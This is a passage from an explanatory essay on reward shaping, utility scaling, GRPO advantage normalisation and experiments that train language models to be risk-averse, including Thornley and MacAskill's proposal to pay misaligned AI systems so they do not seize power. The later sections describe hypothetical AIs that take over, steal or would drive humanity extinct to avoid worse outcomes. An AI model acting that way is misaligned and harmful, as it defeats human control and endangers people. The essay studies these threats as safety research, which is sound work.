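| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

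The return falls from 4 to 2. On the short route it falls from 5 to 5 + 0 − 2 = 3, so the agent still prefers the short route by one point.

The potential at the end has to be 0. If the designer gives the end of the long route a potential of 3 to mark it as desirable, the last reward becomes 0 instead of −3. The long route's return is then 5, and the agent takes it.

Adding a constant c to every reward is sometimes a special case of shaping. If every state has a potential of −c/(1 − γ), then γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) equals c. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, use this to show that we can always make every reward zero or negative without changing how much better one action is than another. This works because their runs never end. In a task that does end, the last state would need the same potential as the others, but its potential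 has to be 0.

### Which rewards are equivalent?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the rewards amount to a positive affine transformation of the returns. They assume a finite number of states and actions and a fixed discount. Two reward functions then express the same preferences over all lotteries of possible runs exactly when we can turn one into the other by a combination of

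- multiplying every reward by the same positive number,
- shaping with a potential that is equal at all possible starting states, and
- changing the rewards of steps that no run can ever include.

The multiplier corresponds to a in au + b, and the negative of the starting state's potential corresponds to b. If two starting states had potentials of 2 and 7, runs from the first would lose 2 and runs from the second would lose 7. This could change a preference between runs with different starts, but it would not change what the agent does, because the agent cannot choose where it starts.

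An agent chooses among policies, and there are far fewer of these than lotteries over runs. More changes to the reward function therefore preserve the ranking of policies than preserve the ranking of lotteries. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by positive scaling, shaping with any potential, and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability, with a reward of 4 on the left and 0 on the right. Changing both rewards to 2 keeps the average at 2, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

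But this equivalence depends on the environment. If the action starts to lead left 90 per cent of the time, its average reward is 3.6 under the old rewards and still 2 under the new ones. An agent that could get 3 by doing something else would now take the action under the old rewards but not under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds have changed, a reward function that was equivalent in the original environment can give an action any average reward in the new one.

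If we care only about the optimal policies, even more changes to the rewards are harmless. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions with returns of 5, 4 and 0. Changing these to 5, −100 and 4.9 leaves the best action the same. With many states, we can give each state any value, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all the others fall short by any amount. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, some pairs of reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

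These differences matter when an agent fails to find or cannot carry out the best policy. If the first of the three actions becomes unavailable, an agent with the old numbers takes the second action and an agent with the new numbers takes the third. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be wise, because learning algorithms often do not reach the optimum.

### When the unit matters

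All this assumes that the agent takes the best option it can find. Many learning agents instead choose randomly but favour better options. A common rule gives each option a probability proportional to exp(utility/temperature), where the temperature is a positive number that sets how random the choices are. At a temperature of 1, an agent with utilities of 1 and 0 for two options takes the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. Multiplying the utilities by 10 raises this to 99.995 per cent.

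Adding a constant to every utility still leaves the agent's choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exp(utility/temperature) by the same number. At a given temperature, then, only the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary, since changing the unit would change those probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole runs. If we know the temperature, the agent's policy determines its rewards except for shaping and changes that preserve each action's expected reward. Without knowing the temperature, we cannot tell utilities ten times as large from a temperature a tenth as high.

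We get the same rule if the agent maximises expected utility plus a bonus for variety, equal to the temperature times the entropy of its choice probabilities. Entropy is −p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …, which is 0 when the choice is certain and about 0.69 when two options are equally likely. With a temperature of 1 and utilities of 1 and 0, always taking the better option scores 1, while taking it 73 per cent of the time scores 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, the highest possible score. With utilities of 10 and 0, the same mixture scores only 7.89 and certainty scores 10, so the agent does best by taking the better option almost every time.

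This agent prefers a mixture to either of its parts, which violates the independence axiom. So training with an entropy bonus does not maximise expected utility, as Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* When actions have deterministic results and the temperature is 1, the trained agent chooses each run with probability proportional to exp(return).

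Suppose that at every step of the short and long routes the agent has two buttons that do the same thing. There are 2 ways to take the short route and 16 ways to take the long one, so the chance of the long route is 16e⁴/(16e⁴ + 2e⁵), or about 75 per cent. The agent favours the long route despite its lower return because it collects an entropy bonus at every step, and the long route has more steps. If we multiply all the rewards by 10, the agent takes the long route only about 0.04 per cent of the time. An expected-utility maximiser would take the short route in both cases.

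Eysenbach and Levine describe problems in which such randomness is useful. Suppose a biscuit is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and an agent with no memory keeps trying until it finds the biscuit. If it always tries the left jar, it may never succeed. Their analysis implies that it should choose each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the biscuit's chance of being there, which means trying the left jar two thirds of the time. This takes 1.8 tries on average. An entropy bonus produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. Doubling those rewards makes the agent try the left jar 80 per cent of the time, which raises the average to 2 tries.

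People who train language models often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight times the average of ln(new probability/old probability). The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/weight). Suppose the reference model gives an answer with a reward of 1 only 10 per cent of the time, and one with a reward of 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1, the best policy gives the better answer 23 per cent of the time. If we multiply the rewards by 10, this rises to 99.96 per cent. Scaling up the rewards therefore has the same effect on the best policy as reducing the weight.

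We can also learn more from noisy choices than from consistent ones. If someone always picks the run with the higher return, we learn only which return is higher. If they follow the exponential rule and pick the better run 73 per cent of the time, we also learn that the returns differ by one temperature unit. Skalse and colleagues show that such noisy comparisons narrow down the rewards further than noiseless ones. We gain this extra information only if the errors follow the exponential rule, and people's errors may not. We can similarly infer a language model's attitude to risk from its choice probabilities.

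### The same optimum, learned differently

Changing an agent's rewards can affect whether it finds the best policy, even if the same policy remains best. Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future return from each action in each state. The agent accepted or rejected jobs for a set of servers and earned more for accepting higher-priority jobs. The task never ended, so adding a constant to every reward should not have mattered. The researchers ran five versions, adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, and corrected the scores for the constant. The agent still learned very differently across the five versions.

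With γ = 0.99, adding 8 to every reward adds 800 to every true value. The agent has to learn this common amount separately for each action, and small errors in it can hide the differences that should guide its choices. Naik and colleagues give an example with three states whose values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average reward from every reward lowers these values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. When the agent estimated the average reward while learning and subtracted it, it learned about equally well in all five versions. The 2025 study of continuing tasks found that this kind of centring improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested.

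Adding a constant to every reward also affects how much an agent explores. Agents often start with value estimates near 0. If every reward is negative, an action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, so it tries the others. If every reward is positive, it tends to repeat actions it has already tried. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that shifting the rewards is equivalent to starting with different estimates. Negative shifts encouraged exploration, while positive ones helped agents that had to learn cautiously from a fixed set of recorded data.

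Researchers can also use the harmless changes to check a learning method. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines a popular method that trains an agent without any rewards, so that it can later act well on whatever rewards it receives. If we multiply those rewards by a positive number and add a constant, the true values of the agent's actions change in a simple way, and the method's estimates should change in the same way. In an environment with only three states, the estimates were still off by about 10⁻⁴ after 100,000 training steps, whereas the error of a simplified version was about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence that the original method had not reached the correct values.

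### Dividing by the spread within a group

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checker or another model gives each answer a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

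Subtracting the average removes any constant, and dividing by the spread removes any positive multiplier, so a positive affine transformation of a group's rewards leaves the advantages the same. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it does not matter whether wrong answers get 0 or −1 when right ones get 1. But the uniqueness theorem allows only one multiplier for all outcomes, while GRPO uses a different one for each question and so discards how much more is at stake in one question than in another.

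Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came across this problem in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, when they trained models to recommend films, books and music. Suppose 40 people have answered a request, and each title on the model's list earns the share of those people who named it. In one group of eight lists, a single list includes a title that one person named, so it earns 1/40 and the others earn 0. In another group, a single list includes a title that all 40 named, so it earns 1 and the others earn 0. Both of these lists get the same advantage, about 2.65. In one training run with such fractional rewards, the model moved very far from its starting point after about 850 steps. Li and colleagues regard that run as a worst case, because another model trained well once they controlled the length of its lists.

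*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards keeps only the sign of the difference, so rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. With larger groups, in a task with a bonus for diverse answers, the division shifted the predicted settling point of the model's probabilities by up to 0.19. A trained model with nine billion parameters settled within 0.01 of the prediction.

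When answers are simply right or wrong and the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it multiplies that question's influence by 1/√(p(1 − p)). *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) plots this factor, which is 2 when p is one half and about 10 when p is 1 or 99 per cent. With large groups, the training signal is therefore the slope of 2 arcsin √p rather than the slope of p. A higher chance of success on any one question is still better, but training now adds up a transformed chance of success across questions. Squaring an agent's utilities before averaging them had a similar effect, since it preserved their order but changed the agent's choices among gambles.

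For example, suppose the model could raise its success rate from 50 to 60 per cent on one question, or from 1 to 7 per cent on another. The first change adds more correct answers, but on the transformed scale it is worth 0.20 and the second is worth 0.34, so training favours the second. A developer might want this extra weight on hard questions, but it also applies to questions the model already gets right nearly every time.

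The division also means that multiplying all the rewards by 10 no longer weakens the penalty for leaving the reference policy, if that penalty is separate from the rewards, as it is in the version of GRPO that Li and colleagues used. The developer has to change the penalty's weight instead.

Not all developers divide this way. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants, Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but does not divide, and DAPO, which changes the groups that contribute to training. Subtracting a question's average does not change the objective, because the model does not choose which question it gets. According to Li and colleagues, other methods divide by the spread of a whole batch of questions, which preserves the relative sizes of the rewards within the batch.

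Whether it helps to divide by each group's spread seems to depend on the rewards. When a learned model scores the answers, small differences between scores may be mostly noise, and dividing by a small spread magnifies them. With such scores, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. Leaving it out made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a two-billion-parameter model, dividing by each group's spread helped.

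*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Leaving out both the division and an adjustment for answer length gave accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, against 52.6 per cent for the standard method. The average gain was no larger than the difference between the two runs. Training lasted only 80 steps and every version was still changing when it ended, so the experiment could not show whether they would eventually settle on different policies.

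## Language models trained to be cautious with money

Developers who shift or rescale a learning agent's rewards usually hope to leave its preferences unchanged. In Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI systems, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to deliberately change one part of those preferences, the attitude to risk. Researchers have now tried training several language models this way. To tell what the training changed, we first need to know how cautious such models already are, and whether their choices are consistent enough for a utility function to describe them.

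### Choosing between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the other an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The models had to answer A or B without reasoning first. For the seven models whose internals are public, Buchanan and Foster read the score, called a logit, that the model gives each answer. A model chooses between answers by the exponential rule that many learning agents use, with logits in place of utilities. For the other five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated the probability of each answer mainly by asking the same questions many times.

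They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

and that its logit is κV plus a constant that is the same for both options. Since μ² + σ² is the average of the squared return, V is just the expected utility of a return x when u(x) = x − βx². The scale κ is the multiplier in a positive affine transformation. Changing it leaves the model's preferences the same and only makes it pick the better option more or less reliably. Changing β bends the utility function, and two functions with different values of β are never cardinally the same.

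Gemma 4 (31B) and Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, have the same preferences on this model of their choices, because both have a β of about 0.004. Their values of κ differ, at 1.48 and 0.39, so when one portfolio is better by one unit of utility, Gemma picks it 81 per cent of the time and Haiku 60 per cent.

All twelve models were averse to risk, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). This difference is large enough to reverse some choices. Qwen should prefer a return of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 to a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 (expected utility 6.9 against 4.6), while Ministral should prefer the second (3.6 against −1.4). The formula fitted the seven open models well and Claude 4.6 Sonnet rather poorly.

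Buchanan and Foster also ran six tests of consistency. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. When the researchers gradually improved a portfolio, the models' preferences switched at some point, as they should. Cyclic preferences were rare, although Claude 4.5 Haiku failed about one in seven of the checks for them. Most models kept to the answers A and B, but Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on other words.

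The models did much worse on the remaining two tests. When both options were the same portfolio, several models nearly always chose the same letter. This is harmless in itself, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for it by presenting the other pairs in both orders. They then added a third portfolio that was worse than either of the first two. This should not affect the odds between those two, but it did for every model. Gemma 4 scored lowest, at 0.12 out of 1, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

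Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but its strength of preference is not. They define strength of preference as the gap between logits, which is κ times the difference in utility. The model's preferences stay the same if the extra portfolio changes only κ. If it also changes β, the preferences change, but we would notice only when the two portfolios were nearly equally good.

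None of the six tests covers von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which concerns mixing two gambles with a third. (The test with the extra portfolio is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition.) Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested expected utility more directly. They fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of options, some of which were lotteries, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The two values were closer in larger models.

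*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the first part of this procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes that involved religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. But a prediction counts as correct if it matches the option the model chose, so this is evidence that the ranking is consistent, not that the gaps between utilities are meaningful. The study also reports that outcomes a model said it preferred did not reliably work as incentives for its behaviour.

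A model can also act cautiously because it overestimates the danger, just as the Italian bank's clients might have been pessimistic rather than risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster avoid most of this problem by stating the risks. For situations where nobody states them, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates the risk a model perceives from the decision it then makes, and measures its attitude to risk from the second step alone.

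### Setting β by training

Buchanan and Foster next tried to set β themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B), which had a β of 0.009, until the gaps between its logits matched those of a utility function they had picked. They aimed for a β of 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk, in one version and 0.0045 in the other. Both targets were below the original β, which means less caution.

On portfolios that were not in the training data, the two versions had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors they fall outside by tiny margins.

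The training also raised κ from 0.04 to 1.00 in one version and 0.72 in the other. When one portfolio was better by one unit of utility, the original model picked it 51 per cent of the time, and the new versions would pick it 73 and 67 per cent of the time. Only the change in β altered the model's preferences. Both versions still always favoured portfolios that were better on both counts. This is about as clean a change in risk attitude as anyone has produced, but Buchanan and Foster looked only at portfolios, so we don't know what else the training did.

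### Ten cents a day

Thornley and MacAskill worry that AI systems may turn out misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might try to seize power because it has little to lose. One answer is to pay it to cooperate. But if its utility is linear in resources and it thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, we would have to offer it more than half the universe.

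Some researchers propose training AI systems towards constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which is caution that does not vary with wealth. They write the utility of wealth w as 1 − exp(−αw), which expresses the same preferences as −exp(−αw) because the two differ only by a constant. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − 0.368) = 0.316, the same as about $38 for certain.

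This function never exceeds 1 at any level of wealth, and $394 is enough to bring it just over 0.98. The expected utility of a 51 per cent chance of $394 is therefore slightly more than 0.5, while that of a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe is slightly less. An AI with these preferences would choose the chance of $394, a sum equivalent to about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller, which would make the AI almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, it would still prefer a 51 per cent chance of $3.94 million to a 50 per cent chance of the universe.

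Making the AI much more cautious would backfire. With α = 0.1, a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 has an expected utility of 0.63, and a 51 per cent chance of $394 has an expected utility of only 0.51, so the AI would steal.

CARA is practical for training because we can tell which choice is right without knowing what else the AI owns or expects to receive. Let X be the gain from the gamble on offer, and let Y be an independent gain or loss that the AI faces anyway. The average of exp(−α(X + Y)) is the average of exp(−αX) multiplied by the average of exp(−αY). The second factor is the same positive number for every gamble on offer, so it does not affect how the gambles rank. Among expected-utility maximisers, only CARA agents and risk-neutral ones can always ignore Y.

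### Two paperclip-maximizers

Suppose a dollar always buys one paperclip and two AI systems care only about paperclips. The first has a utility of p for p paperclips, and the second has a utility of 1 − exp(−0.01p). Thornley and MacAskill remark that both could fairly be called a "paperclip-maximizer".

The two AIs' utility functions are ordinally the same, so the AIs agree about every choice between sure numbers of paperclips. To compare their preferences over gambles, we can scale both functions so that 0 paperclips have a utility of 0 and 100 have a utility of 1. Forty paperclips then have a utility of 0.4 for the first AI and 0.52 for the second, so the functions are cardinally different. The first AI will trade 40 paperclips for a chance of 100, with none otherwise, if that chance is above 40 per cent, and the second only if it is above 52 per cent.

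The shared name therefore fits both AIs if it means an AI that cares only about paperclips and always prefers more of them. If it means an AI that maximises the average number of paperclips, it fits only the first. Thornley and MacAskill make the remark while discussing which of the two kinds of AI is more likely to result from training, and they are arguing that the second utility function is hardly more complicated than the first. They do not claim that the two AIs would act alike, since there would then be no reason to prefer the second.

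Elsewhere, Thornley and MacAskill treat risk attitude as part of an AI's values. An AI that values each additional paperclip equally, knows that each dollar buys one, and chooses whatever it believes best serves its values will be risk-neutral about dollars. If training makes it cautious about dollars, the training must have changed its values, its beliefs about what dollars can buy, or its tendency to act on those values and beliefs. Thornley and MacAskill think a change in values is most likely, because a deluded or irrational AI would do badly in the rest of its training.

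The alternative they consider less likely is that the AI wrongly believes each further dollar buys fewer paperclips. This would be hard to detect from gambles for money alone, because the AI would turn down the same bets. Its preferences among gambles for paperclips would not change, and it would lose its caution with money as soon as it learned the real price of paperclips.

### Would the caution last?

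Thornley and MacAskill admit that it seems unwise to prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of everything. A clever AI might agree and change its mind. They reply that the AI would have no inconsistency to correct. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and nobody can exploit it with a money pump.

A CARA agent also has no reason to accept a series of identical, independent bets if it refuses a single one. Other cautious agents may turn down a favourable bet once but accept a hundred such bets together, because the wins and losses tend to even out, and may then decide to treat each bet as one of a long series. For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalents of independent bets add up. With α = 0.01, an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $70 is as bad as losing about $7 for certain, and a hundred of these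 bets are as bad as losing about $701, even though they gain $1,000 on average.

Consistency therefore gives the AI no reason to abandon its caution, but also no reason to keep it, since a risk-neutral AI is just as consistent. Whether an AI would keep preferences that look foolish to it depends on how it reasons about its own goals, which the four conditions do not determine. Real AI systems will also only approximate CARA. Thornley and MacAskill accept that these arguments could therefore still apply in some cases, but they think that would be true of any AI with limited computing power.

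The other objections they discuss are mostly about safety. Payment gives a misaligned AI more resources, but ten cents a day adds little to the power of a system that may already be running companies. Outsiders could try to outbid us, but an AI with α = 0.01 that is 51 per cent sure of receiving our $394 would turn down any rival offer, however large, that it was only 50 per cent sure of. They concede that the scheme fails if an AI is nearly certain it could take over. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems that could help align the later ones.

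A further dollar adds less utility to a cautious AI when the AI is richer. These differences in utility describe only its choices among gambles, so they don't imply that it would stop working hard once it had some money.

I find one objection harder to answer than the rest.

The CARA curve levels off as gains grow but falls ever more steeply as losses grow. With α = 0.01, an AI would turn down any gain, however large, if it came with more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing $1,000. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was cautious about it in the same way, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish outcome. Thornley and MacAskill even consider that such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

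They reply that payment still helps, because the AI could use the money to soften a catastrophe. If it is more than 90 per cent sure it could, it will obey instructions that make catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. But some instructions might multiply a very small risk by 1,000, so they advise developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. This AI ranks sure amounts of welfare exactly as a risk-neutral one does, so a change in risk attitude alone can make a well-meaning system dangerous.

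### From $100 to astronomical sums

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power, so the proposal depends on caution carrying over from small bets to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the model on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it gambles with prizes so large that a note had to explain what they stood for. Thornley co-authored both this study and the later experiment on written characters.

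They compared several kinds of training, all aimed at α = 0.01:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 1,000 worked answers that calculated the expected utilities.
- Tie-training replaced 300 of those questions with ones in which two or three options were exactly equally good.
- In direct preference optimisation, the model learned from 600 pairs of answers to favour the cautious answer over a risk-neutral one.

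Before training, the model chose the cautious option in 2.45 per cent of the astronomical gambles. Afterwards it did so in about 65, 67 and 46 per cent respectively. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from Google and Meta, with no significant loss on a test of general knowledge. So caution carries over across 98 orders of magnitude, but the best version still took the risky option about a third of the time. If an AI rebelled at that rate, its caution would be a poor safeguard.

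Even a perfect score would not show that a model had learned the intended utility function. In one of the medium-stakes questions, a model with $70,000 in the bank must choose between two gambles. The first has a 14 per cent chance of losing it all and otherwise gains $28,000. The second has a 22 per cent chance of losing it all and otherwise gains $890,000. An agent with α = 0.01 is so averse to losing $70,000 that it simply picks the gamble with the lower chance of ruin, which is the first. An agent with α = 0.1 would do the same, as would one following the rule "avoid ruin". Yet these agents differ over small bets. An even chance of winning $100 is worth $38 to the agent with α = 0.01 but only about $7 to the agent with α = 0.1.

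### A character on paper

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach caution without showing the model any such questions. They wrote descriptions of a cautious character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included the CARA formula with α = 0.01. One copy of a model was given the description and acted as the teacher. A second copy, without the description, answered 960 open-ended questions on topics such as careers, lawsuits and farming, and training moved its answers towards what the teacher would have written. They did this with twelve versions of the description and four models, two Qwen and two Gemma.

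Training changed the Gemma models far more than the Qwen models. With the best description, the share of cautious choices in gambles at medium to astronomical stakes rose from 10 to 86 per cent for Gemma 4 (12B) and from 14 to 91 per cent for Gemma 4 (31B). It rose from 44 to 54 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and from 19 to 39 per cent for the larger one. All four models were cautious when given the description to read, so the Qwen models could apply it but did not learn to behave that way without it. Descriptions of what the character is like worked better than instructions for particular situations.

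Dhoot and colleagues also trained the same models with Zhang and colleagues' methods and asked all of them about other resources. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched α = 0.01.

| Model | Training | Its own money | GPU hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (12B) | None | 10 | 19 | 16 | 23 |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | Best character | 86 | 75 | 32 | 57 |
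| Gemma 4 (12B) | Tie-training | 59 | 83 | 51 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | None | 14 | 23 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Best character | 91 | 81 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Tie-training | 89 | 54 | 35 | 81 |

The low figures on the right may be intended, because the description says that the character is cautious with its own resources but follows a user's wishes about the user's money. The larger Gemma model seems to have learned this distinction. It became cautious with its own money and computing time, and hardly changed when lives or a user's money were at stake. Tie-training made the same model almost as cautious with its own money, but also made it cautious with the user's, which would not suit a user who wanted the highest average return. The comparison somewhat favours the characters, because each is the best of twelve and tie-training had a single run.

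The larger Gemma model did much worse on small gambles. Dhoot and colleagues wrote 64 questions close to the point of indifference, in which an agent with α = 0.01 should take the gamble and one with α = 0.1 should not. Before training, the model took the gamble every time, including when its prompt contained the same description of measured caution. After training, it refused every time. When it could divide a budget between a safe option and a gamble, all its answers were closer to what an agent with α = 0.1 would do than to the intended amount. It typically put nothing into the gamble and answered in two tokens. Training on the description had made the model's behaviour closer to a refusal to bet than to measured caution, which the main test had not revealed.

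The Qwen models, which had seemed to learn less, were much better calibrated. They took at least 97 per cent of the favourable gambles, and both typically put 16 per cent of the budget into the gamble, compared with an ideal of usually about 13 per cent. They wrote thousands of tokens of working before answering. In the main test, the models were instructed to think briefly and give only a label, which may be why the Qwen models did worse there.

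### Impatience and other side effects

All four models also became more likely to choose an immediate reward over a larger later one. Dhoot and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and compared the cautious characters with three others: a risk-neutral one, a risk-seeking one, and the keeper of a small-town mineral museum. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured the immediate reward.

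| Model | Before training | Cautious (average of 12) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking | Museum keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 55 | 68 | 57 | 57 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 33 | 72 | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Gemma 4 (12B) | 25 | 43 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 7 | 26 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Training on the museum keeper accounts for about half the rise in impatience on the Qwen models, but little or none of it on the Gemma models. Some of the rise on Qwen therefore comes from training on any character. The risk-neutral description, which shares most of its wording with the cautious ones, left impatience about the same or reduced it, so something about the cautious descriptions seems to make models impatient. Perhaps the models treat a later reward as less certain, in which case their impatience is partly caution about risk. Questions that guaranteed the later reward could test this.

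A model can become more cautious about gambles without becoming much more impatient. Direct preference optimisation made the larger Qwen model choose cautiously in 43 per cent of the gambles, slightly more than the 39 per cent with the best character. It raised the model's preference for immediate rewards only from 33 to 36 per cent, while that character raised it to 78 per cent. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the impatience comes from the character rather than the caution.

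The two kinds of training also differ in how the models describe themselves. After tie-training, the larger Gemma model chose cautiously in 89 per cent of the gambles, but it endorsed cautious statements about itself 53 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent before. Training with the written characters raised that figure to between 93 and 99 per cent. Both kinds of training produced much the same change if we go only by choices among gambles for the model's own money, but not if values also include how an agent sees itself.

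Most other effects of the cautious characters were small. Scores for general knowledge barely moved, and answers to questions about seeking power or wealth changed only modestly or inconsistently. By contrast, the risk-seeking character cut the larger Gemma model's share of power-seeking answers from 89 to 52 per cent and its share of wealth-seeking answers from 81 to 27 per cent, although the character's description includes the claim that there is no such thing as enough.

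Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest had the side effect of making them more averse to risk, and that too much of this training made their investment forecasts overly cautious. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared models at different stages of training. Standard utility functions described models fairly well after they had learned to follow instructions, but less well before that stage and after further training on human feedback. Training can therefore affect whether a model has anything like a utility function, as well as which one it has.

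To show that only a model's risk attitude had changed, researchers would have to find that it still ranked all sure outcomes as before. Dhoot and colleagues came close to checking this when they asked their models to compare pairs drawn from 500 people, places, objects and ideas. They report how decisive and consistent the answers were, and both measures stayed close to their earlier levels on the larger Gemma model. But a model could be just as decisive and consistent about a different ranking, so researchers would need to compare the rankings from before and after training to settle the question.
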